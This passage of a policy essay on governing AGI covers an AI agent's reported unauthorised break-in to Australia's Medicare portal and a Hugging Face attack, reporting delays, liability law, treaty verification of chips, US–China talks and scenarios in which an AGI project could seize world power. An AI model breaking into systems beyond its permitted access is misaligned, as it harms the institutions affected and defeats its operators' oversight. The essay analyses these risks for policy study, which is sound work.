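A strict reporting deadline could have shortened only the smaller part of the 83-day delay between the breach and the email. OpenAI documented the breach on 12 August, 54 days after it happened. A 72-hour limit starting then would have required a report by 15 August, 26 days earlier than OpenAI made one, and California's 15-day limit would have required one by 27 August. Neither limit would have shortened the first 54 days, because a reporting deadline has no effect while nobody knows there is anything to report. Shortening that period would take a duty to monitor agents while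 they work, which is much closer to what OpenAI has asked California to require.

Australia was slow too. The email arrived at 2.42 in the morning in an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute. An international body could fix part of this by keeping a list of officials whom AI companies must call at any hour. Governments could also publish the phone numbers themselves.

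### Countries without a say

Many governments have less influence than Australia's, whose prime minister could complain to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI examined seven major initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles, the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention. It found that 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly in the global South, had taken part in none of them, and only seven countries had taken part in all.

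The figure measures participation and is only weak evidence of what the participants achieved. Australia took part in most of the seven initiatives and still learned of the breach 83 days late. Joining the discussions wouldn't have helped the other countries much either, unless the discussions had produced a duty to report.

The UN has since given every member a place to discuss AI, the Global Dialogue. It also has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members from every region. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, explains that the panel is meant to assemble the evidence and the Dialogue to turn it into direction for policymakers. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, just before the first Dialogue, which the UN had scheduled for 6 and 7 July in Geneva. A full assessment is due in 2027, according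 to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*.

The UN scientific panel's preliminary report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and governance, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Some of its findings bear directly on AGI. The panel concluded that nobody can scientifically guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations was accumulating, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. It also cited estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%.

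When the report came out, neither OpenAI nor Australia knew that the agent had broken into the Medicare portal 12 days earlier. The panel warned that clear evidence about AI may arrive too late to act on, and it has no power to collect such evidence from companies. The General Assembly asked the panel for assessments that inform policy without prescribing it. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can inspect a laboratory, impose a deadline or order anyone to report an incident.

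More guidelines probably wouldn't help poorer countries much. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports the panel's finding that more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines already exist, but they are inconsistent and rarely tested to see whether they work. Many developing countries also depend on systems that they cannot inspect or audit. If a country like this received a notice like Australia's, it might have to ask OpenAI what had happened to its own server.

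### Whether national law can fill the gaps

Some lawyers think governments can deal with AI by adapting existing laws. California is trying this. In November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance doctrine, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Public nuisance is an old doctrine that states have used against polluters, among others. If a court applied it to careless AI testing, the court could order safeguards during testing, which SB 53 barely covers. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

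Criminal law is harder to adapt. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, explains in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* that an offence such as unauthorised access to data requires intent or knowledge. An AI agent has no legal personality, so the law can't attribute either to it. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company had the intent or knowledge, even though the agent did something its operator didn't direct or foresee. Australia and the United States are both parties to the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, which covers cross-border crimes, but the access offence it requires countries to adopt also has to be intentional.

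Nobody has tested whether the agent in the Medicare case broke current law. The Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. But Albanese didn't answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges for that reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

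Civil law has fewer problems with software. In law, an "agent" is someone who acts on behalf of another person, called the principal, who can be liable for what the agent does. The American Law Institute's 2006 summary of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so a program can't be an agent in this sense. Companies can still be liable for what their programs do. In 2024 Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own bad advice about a refund. The tribunal rejected the argument and made the airline pay. A hospital that suffered losses after an AI agent broke into its computers could sue the company behind the agent for negligence, but the hospital would have to show that reasonable precautions would have prevented the damage.

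Legislators can also write offences that don't depend on the agent's state of mind. The Australian government's review of the Medicare breach suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model engaged in harmful conduct that the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to stop. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials. Prosecutors would still have to argue about which steps were reasonable, but they wouldn't have to prove that anyone at the company wanted the agent to hack anything.

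In December 2025 Australia dropped plans for mandatory AI guardrails and chose to rely on existing laws. Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor, welcomed the plan to look for specific gaps first, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist, compared it to regulating drones with road rules. Less than a year later the agent had broken into the portal, and the government accepted all 18 recommendations from its review. It now plans mandatory standards, independent checks on models, and a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents "rapidly". Johnson was right that existing laws weren't enough, but Australia could respond with new national laws without waiting for a global body.

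A fairly small change could also fix the reporting gap between countries. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, states adopted a convention that requires them to notify one another of nuclear accidents whose effects might cross a border. They used the existing International Atomic Energy Agency to pass on the information. A similar treaty for AI would need an office to receive reports, but that office wouldn't need to control or even license an AGI.

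National law works best when a government has something the company wants. Australia did, because OpenAI and Anthropic both had partnerships with planned data centres there that were awaiting government clearance, according to TimesLIVE. Vanuatu has no comparable leverage, and companies could easily ignore its fines. Even in a mid-sized market, a large company could decide that paying the penalties would cost less than slowing down.

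A more basic limit of liability is that a company can't pay more than it is worth. If an AI company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion in damage, a court could take everything it owned and still leave the victims with nine-tenths of the loss. Liability would therefore give the owners a reason to prevent only the damage they might have to pay for. If the disaster were bad enough, there might be no court left to hear the case. Governments can correct for this by requiring inspections and licences before anything goes wrong, but each country can impose them only on companies within its jurisdiction.

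These remedies would do little about an AGI that a government ran for itself. Foreign courts generally can't try a state for its official acts, the state's own regulators answer to it, and the main AI laws exempt its national security work. Other states could protest, impose sanctions or try to negotiate, but a treaty would bind the government only if it had joined.

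## Could states create and enforce such a body?

The governments that matter most for AGI would also give up the most by signing a treaty about it. States could create a body like Bullock's only if the leading ones gained by joining, other members could detect and punish cheating, and all this happened before somebody built an AGI outside the agreement. Because the body would control the world's only AGI, it would need inspections to make sure that no second one exists. Lesser agreements, such as a promise between two governments to phone each other after an accident, need much less and can work without inspections.

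### Why a state would join

Suppose that states A and B can each race to build AGI or hold back. The table shows their scores, using invented numbers and listing A's score first. If both hold back, each scores 3. If only one races, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. If both race, there is a 12% chance of a disaster in which each scores −10. Otherwise, each has an even chance of scoring 5 or 0. Each state's expected score if both race is therefore 0.88 × 2.5 − 0.12 × 10 = 1.

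| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B each score more by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and score 1, although both would prefer 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose they sign an agreement to hold back. Inspectors catch a secret project with probability *p*, early enough for the other state to start racing too, and the cheating state also loses *F* points through a penalty such as lost trade. A state that cheats an honest partner has an expected score of 5(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *F*). Honesty scores 3, so it is the better choice when *p*(4 + *F*) is more than 2. Inspectors would have to catch more than half of all secret projects if there were no penalty, and more than a quarter if the penalty were 4.

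If A believes B is already cheating, it expects only *p* from staying honest, because it scores 1 if it catches B and joins the race, and 0 if it doesn't. If A cheats too, it expects 1 − *pF*. Without a penalty, cheating is better unless detection is perfect. Good inspectors can sustain an agreement between states that trust each other, but they can't give a distrustful state a reason not to cheat unless somebody also punishes cheats. The next table shows the scores when *p* is 0.5 and *F* is 4.

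| | B keeps the agreement | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the agreement | 3, 3 | 0.5, 1 |
| A cheats | 1, 0.5 | −1, −1 |

Both states now do better by keeping the agreement, whatever the other does.

Real states aren't evenly matched, though. A leading state with an 80% chance of winning expects a payoff of 4 from a race before counting the risk of disaster, so it would accept an agreement worth 3 only if it thought that risk was above one in 14, or about 7%. Nobody can measure the risk that precisely, and two well-informed officials could easily disagree about whether it is above or below 7%.

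Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes President Trump telling reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI is super intelligence). Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Both governments may prefer a race if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100%, which would mean at least one estimate is too high.

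An agreement could give the leader a larger share than the follower. If the risk of disaster is 5%, the leader expects 3.3 from a race and the follower expects 0.45, so both would gain from a deal that gave them 4 and 2. A body with one vote per state would find it hard to offer such a deal, which is a good argument for unequal votes, such as the 52% that Forethought would give the United States.

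### Counting the chips

Compute is the easiest part of AI development to check, because training a large model takes a great deal of electricity and thousands of specialised chips, which few factories can make. Inspectors would have no similar physical evidence of an idea for a better training method.

Inspectors could begin with sales records. Manufacturers would report the serial number and buyer of every advanced chip, owners would report when they resold or scrapped one, and inspectors would visit a random sample of sites to check serial numbers against the register. Governments don't have such a register now, and smugglers evade existing export controls. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, Center for a New American Security, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024,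 most likely about 140,000. If 140,000 chips worked together, each at 40% of a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would pass California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks.

A chip could also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. If the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal can make the round trip faster than light. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, had built optional software that uses such delays. A treaty would have to make such software compulsory and stop owners from extracting the key and using it elsewhere.

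Records held by American companies will also cover a smaller share of the world's chips if China makes its own. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while China tried to build its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thinks China is probably many years behind. Export controls may help keep China behind, but they also give it a reason to build factories that foreign inspectors have never seen.

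Large data centres are hard to hide. A site with 100,000 chips needs about 140 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. The research group Epoch AI estimates the capacity of the largest sites from satellite images, permits and the cooling equipment on their roofs. Inspectors inside the building could count the chips and check the cables between them. Training one large model requires very fast connections between chips, so members could agree to keep their chips in small groups linked only by slow connections.

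### Checking what the chips did

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for inspectors to check what chips were used to train, which counting the chips doesn't show. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights it was working on, and the owner would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would later collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the owner to show which training run had produced them. They would then repeat a few short stretches of that run to see whether they got the recorded weights.

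Inspecting a small sample of chips can be effective. If a secret project uses 5% of the chips in a data centre and inspectors examine 100 at random, the chance that they miss it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But they can only sample chips they know about. Repeating a training run to check it also gives slightly different weights each time, because computers round their results and may add numbers in a different order. Inspectors would have to accept small differences without allowing them to conceal cheating.

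Owners of AI models won't want to reveal their weights or data to inspectors from a rival state. The sealed systems used for structured transparency could let inspectors check the training without seeing the weights or data, but both states would have to trust the hardware, which one of them might have made.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, conclude that states could eventually verify compliance using six largely independent methods. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. They add that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices. Governments could therefore begin soon with satellites, electricity records, sales registers and site visits. These could show that nobody had built an undeclared site that uses as much electricity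 as a small power station produces, but not that a declared site had never trained a forbidden model.

People inside the companies could fill part of this gap. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, and to let staff report risks anonymously to boards, regulators and independent experts. A treaty could give employees in every member state a similar right to contact the inspectors, but governments may not honour that right. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison.

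None of these methods would show whether an AGI was a unitary agent or an open agency, since either could run on the same chips. The body Bullock proposes would also need to inspect written plans, permissions and approvals. Even if it could do that at its own site, it would still have to prove that nobody had an AGI of any design elsewhere.

### What escapes the count

Better training methods would weaken any limit on computing, including MAGIC's. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At 40% of top speed, 100,000 of the chips described above need 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. After five years of improvement at that rate, about 550 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time, using less than a megawatt.

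The halving time is estimated at eight months but could plausibly be anywhere from five to 14. A cheat would need about 24 chips if it were five months, or about 5,000 if it were 14. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the past improvement appeared only in large training runs and that small models had gained far less. If this is right, someone hiding a few hundred chips can't count on the full benefit, and inspectors have more time than the eight-month estimate implies.

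Efficient projects already exist. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips in about two months, not counting earlier experiments. The chips would have drawn around three megawatts. The run took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times MAGIC's limit but less than a third of the EU's threshold. A company can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives the small model some of the large one's abilities without the work of discovering them.

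Inspectors couldn't rely on finding one enormous building, because developers don't always need a single site. In 2024, the American company Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion parameters on computers spread over three continents. However, the training took only about 6 × 10²² operations, and slow connections make much larger projects of this kind difficult.

Drafters can respond by lowering the limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) would make owners register any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. This would close many loopholes, but inspectors would have to deal with universities and ordinary companies all over the world, and a state that might accept inspections of 50 giant data centres could easily refuse inspections of 50,000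 small ones.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

States have considered handing a dangerous technology to a global body before. In March 1946 a US government committee, advised by a group that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run the most dangerous nuclear plants. The group didn't think inspections alone could control rival national programmes. If the authority ran the dangerous plants itself, any such plant in national hands would be a violation, which is much easier to establish than whether each government's plant is peaceful. Bullock's single AGI would have the same advantage, because any other AGI would be a violation.

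Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the UN on 14 June 1946. He added penalties for violators that no state could veto. The United States would give up its atomic bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban the weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. The Soviet Union would also keep its veto.

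The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Each side asked the other to take the larger risk first. Under the American proposal, the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign inspectors and stop short of building a bomb while the United States still had several. It also expected the authority to have a pro-American majority. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before it could check Soviet promises. The United States also tested two bombs in the Pacific in July, during the talks. A better draft might also have failed, because Stalin had already started a weapons programme and may have wanted a bomb whatever the terms.

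An AI agreement might avoid the problem of who goes first. The United States leads in AI but doesn't have a monopoly, so it and China could stop large training runs on the same day. The veto would still be a problem.

### Forty years to useful inspections

President Eisenhower proposed a more modest nuclear agency in 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. The agency would help countries with civilian nuclear power, and they would let inspectors check that they weren't diverting this help to weapons. The agency's first inspection rules, from 1961, covered only small reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and obliged members without nuclear weapons to accept checks on all their nuclear material.

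In practice, inspectors mostly visited the places that governments had declared. Iraq had signed the treaty and accepted inspections, but it secretly worked on enriching uranium, partly at a research centre that the inspectors regularly visited. They learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In 1997, 40 years after the IAEA opened and 51 years after Baruch's speech, its board approved the Additional Protocol. The protocol gives inspectors more information, access to more sites and the right to take environmental samples, but governments can still refuse to sign it.

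The treaty also lets the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 choose which inspections to accept. The IAEA was never meant to stop the United States and the Soviet Union from building more bombs, but an AGI agency would mainly have to control the strongest states. Calls for an "IAEA for AI" therefore tend to make the task sound more familiar than it is.

AI also differs from fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that make a nuclear explosion possible:

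| | Fissile material | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amount needed | Changes little; the IAEA counts 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb | Computing needs fall as methods improve |
| Copying | Impossible | A model with a trillion parameters can fit on a portable drive |
| Signs of a violation | Distinctive radioactive particles | Electricity use and heat, like any other data centre |
| Ordinary uses | Mostly power, medicine and research | Nearly every industry |
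| Main suppliers | Uranium deposits in many countries | A few companies that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines |

Only the last row clearly favours AI inspectors. This advantage matters because a few governments could together start controlling the chip supply. It doesn't help after a model is stolen, though, because a thief who returns the model may have kept copies, whereas recovering stolen plutonium removes the danger.

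### Who could punish a great power

Inspectors need somebody to act on what they find. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and still has nuclear weapons after many rounds of sanctions. The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites later that month.

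Those were weaker countries. The United States and China could veto penalties against themselves, so an AGI treaty would need penalties that don't require a new vote. Members could agree in advance to close their markets to a violator's AI or stop servicing its chipmaking machines. These penalties would hurt, but AGI might be worth far more to the violator than the lost trade. In the race table, a penalty of 0.5 would deter a distrustful state from cheating only if inspectors caught at least two-thirds of secret projects.

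*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states may deter one another without a treaty. If one state came close to using AI to dominate the others, its rivals could sabotage its project, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by striking data centres. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction". Such deterrence would avoid the veto, but it depends on rivals knowing how far a project has got. Without that knowledge, a government could attack too late to stop the project, or start a war by attacking an ordinary data centre by mistake.

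Such mistakes are quite likely. Suppose inspectors visit 500 data centres, one of which is cheating, and they have a 90% chance of catching it and a 1% chance of wrongly accusing each honest one. On average, they would make about five false accusations and 0.9 true ones, so only about 15% of their accusations would be right. An accusation that unreliable would justify a second inspection but not a missile strike. Penalties would have to start small and grow with the evidence, which would give a real cheat more time.

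### How much time there is

If talks began in 2027 and took as long as the 11 years between Baruch's speech and the opening of the IAEA, the new body would open in 2038. If it got useful inspection powers 51 years after talks began, it would have them in 2078. On Christoph's timeline of five to seven years, the organisation would be working between 2032 and 2034.

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in April and May, gave a median of 2050 for AGI, assuming that it arrives this century. The panel used a demanding definition, and its members had underestimated recent progress on benchmarks. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI set itself a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

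A body that opened in 2038 would come about five years after the Metaculus forecast date and 12 years before the panel's. The 51-year path would be too slow for either. Christoph's schedule might be just fast enough, but it assumes that governments have already agreed. The nuclear delays came mostly from politics, and governments moved faster when they wanted to. The IAEA, for example, expanded its powers within six years of the discovery in Iraq. Intelsat's founders needed only two years to reach an interim agreement, although it didn't have to prevent secret satellite programmes.

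Waiting also makes inspections harder, because governments that started a register of chips in 2032 would have to find millions that manufacturers had already sold. A register would therefore be worth creating even before governments decided what to do with it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it. Being part of the trade talks gives the dialogue senior people and regular meetings, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt talks about safety.

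Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, then met in Washington. They agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The White House said the dialogue would meet again by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

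Even the incident channel depends on laws that don't fully exist. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make large AI companies report serious incidents at home, and then agree which ones to pass on. He suggested that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. OpenAI's agent did that in Australia, and no law clearly required OpenAI to report it. If the agent had broken into a Chinese portal instead, the US government might have had nothing to pass on for months.

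On 10 November, Bessent described wider aims, saying he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the US–China AI dialogue should discuss next"), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, proposes also discussing what developers must do before they release a system. A shared requirement would be harder to agree on than an exchange of advice about tests, because it would have to bind American companies that Trump doesn't want to restrict.

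Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi spoke more generally of ensuring that AI "always remains under human control".

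The military agreement would be very hard to verify. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, and that they still have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much a person must do. An officer who has four seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is technically involved. An inspector who examined the weapon a month later might find the approval button but couldn't tell whether the officer had ever refused to press it.

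The next US–China AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US–China AI dialogue to begin"). It is unclear whether the dialogue took place. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and their countries' trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) ("China responds to Washington's warning to its companies ahead of the Miami summit").

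The rivalry has continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. The summit produced a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

### Calls to slow down

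The US government has said that it won't slow AI development. VOA quotes Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, which seems to rule out Bullock's agency. But according to Frudd, Trump also said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as the rules didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value. So he may accept a few shared rules that don't reduce the American lead. Bessent insists that the United States "must stay ahead", partly because he sees American models as the best defence against attacks that use Chinese ones.

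Some developers want their governments to go further. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. A company can admit evaluators on its own without losing much of its lead, but it would lose much more by slowing down alone, so the other two steps need a verifiable agreement.

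Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, is now Meta's chief AI officer. On 22 November he published an essay warning that people might not keep control of a superintelligence far more capable than they are, and opposing any "handover" of society to AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence, VOA reports. Some of the people building the technology are now asking for restraint, which may raise politicians' estimates of the danger, but their companies also profit from the race and haven't stopped it.

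### What a crisis could change

Sceptics can point out that a global agency currently fails nearly every test. The US government thinks it is winning, and many of the inspection tools don't exist. Either country could veto any punishment against it, and the technology is moving faster than nuclear diplomacy did. According to VOA, McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

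One reply is that governments could start with something smaller than an agency. Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on a 2018 workshop about cooperation between great powers, recommended early work on concrete issues with lower stakes, to create precedents and infrastructure for later. The incident channel fits this advice well, and would at least give both governments technical staff who know one another. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, think that humanity can't realise the benefits of AI until rivals have a security architecture that keeps relations stable. If so, a global agency may have to wait until relations are stable, since it can't easily create the trust needed to set it up.

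Another reply is that a frightening event could change what governments think is possible. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. They agreed on a hotline the following June and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in August, after only ten days of final negotiations. In the race model, a crisis like this raises the leader's estimate of the risk of disaster. If that estimate rose from 3% to 10%, the leader would accept an agreement worth 3 that it would have refused before.

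But fear doesn't always produce restraint. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the United States built more missiles and founded NASA. If a Chinese model shut down American hospitals, many people in Washington would probably demand faster AI development. Bessent already uses Chinese cyberattacks as an argument for keeping the lead. The attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare breach in 2026 were alarming, but they led to nothing close to a global agency.

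Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the Baruch Plan and the years around it in *International Control of Powerful Technology* and found that radical plans for international control can attract broad support when a technology threatens humanity's existence, but that this support may be fragile and cynical. Governments that endorse an agency in public may expect their rivals to reject it.

The test ban was quick partly because negotiators had been working on one since 1958. It also left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from abroad, because the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered three. After an AI crisis in the next few years, governments would probably also limit only what they could monitor from outside, which would be the very large data centres that satellites can see. An agency that controlled the world's only AGI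 would need much more intrusive inspections than the ones the two countries couldn't agree on in 1963.

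## Would a single agency hold too much power?

An agency strong enough to prevent anyone else from building AGI would also be very hard to restrain. Bullock lists the centralisation of power among his ten challenges. This problem would get worse as the agency succeeded, because better inspections and stiffer penalties would make its monopoly more secure.

### The danger from inside and outside

If the only AGI does exactly what its operators ask, they have as many AI weapons designers, strategists and hackers as their computers can run, all better than the best human experts. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group, or even one person, could use AI like this to seize power.

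As *AI-enabled coups* points out, even a dictator now needs soldiers to use force and civil servants to govern, and these people sometimes refuse. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building, but its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. An AGI that ran the weapons would refuse such an order only if someone had built it to.

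A coup in one country also leaves other countries free to resist. But if the people who ran a global agency used the only AGI for their own purposes, nobody resisting them would have comparable help.

According to the Future of Life Institute's call, Aguirre argues that other governments would correctly regard an AGI loyal to someone else as "an existential threat to their existence as a power structure". They might also doubt that its operator really controlled it.

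In his own essay, Aguirre explains why no reassurance would satisfy rivals. They would have reason to steal or destroy an AGI whether it was uncontrolled, and so a threat to everyone, or controlled by an adversary. The attacks might start with sabotage of training runs or chip factories, but he expects them to end in catastrophic war because each side would think its survival was at stake. He concludes that no existing institution could house an AGI "without inviting immediate attack", though he allows that states might be able to create one that could.

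The risk of attack is partly an argument for a shared agency, since a government has less reason to bomb a data centre it helps control. But a member that expected to lose every important vote would have about as much reason to attack as a non-member. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the agency would have to convince each of them that leaving the AGI alone was safer than attacking it.

### How a project could become a world government

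Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note, describes how the first AGI project could end up governing the world even if nobody had planned it:

1. The developers succeed in making the AGI follow instructions. The project's board has the final say when the instructions are unclear or need changing, so it controls the AGI and any later systems that the AGI helps to build.
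2. The AGI speeds up AI research so much that it soon leads to superintelligence.
3. Superintelligence gives the project an overwhelming advantage. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, quickly build an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence.
4. The board then decides what happens to everyone else. It could give power back, for example by publishing the models, but only if it wanted to.

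The third step depends on the jump in capability being fast, large and concentrated in one project. Suppose a rival is six months behind. If the amount of useful work each project's AI can do doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times ahead, but if it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times ahead. If progress stops after three doublings, the leader is never more than eight times ahead, and the rival catches up six months after the leader stops. Concentration matters because a project that needs new chips from a foreign factory can't make much progress if the factory's owners refuse to supply them.

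Forethought considers a rapid jump fairly likely, but claims only that a jump fast, large and concentrated enough for this scenario can't be ruled out. Its note also calls its list of what superintelligence could do speculative. Even so, an institution meant to last for decades should have rules for this scenario.

Bullock's agency would need such rules even if progress were slow. In a race, a slow leader loses its advantage when the others catch up. A treaty that forbids them to catch up would let the agency keep a six-month lead, and build on it, for as long as the treaty holds. Slow progress would still help, because governments would have time to notice that the agency was becoming too strong and to change its rules while their own armies could still challenge it.

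The risk also depends on who runs the project. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over. A single state is harder to stop, but others could threaten war or withhold parts of the chip supply chain until it shared the AGI. A coalition would be even harder to stop, because it would have more military power, fewer potential adversaries and perhaps control of the whole supply chain.

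When a major power joins a global agency, it loses its reason to attack the agency, but also its ability to resist from outside if something goes wrong. If every major power joined, the only remaining checks would be the ones the members had built into the agency.

Forethought warns that countries left out of the project might steal the model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack. The project's promise to respect their sovereignty is hard to make credible, because they could not enforce it once the project was strong enough to break it.

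### The alternatives concentrate power too

Leaving AGI to a company wouldn't obviously be safer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* described private AI development in 2025 as having minimal oversight. In Forethought's analysis, a company's AGI would by default answer either to the chief executive, which would make autocracy likely, or to the company's governing bodies. In the second case, the chief executive might still outwit or ignore the board, and even a board that kept control would act for the largest shareholders. Bostrom recommends wide international shareholding, but this would distribute profits more widely than control.

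A democratic government has elections and courts, which have at least been tested as checks on political power. But *AI-enabled coups* names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to stage a coup using AI. Foreigners would also have no vote in a national project, however well the country's democracy worked.

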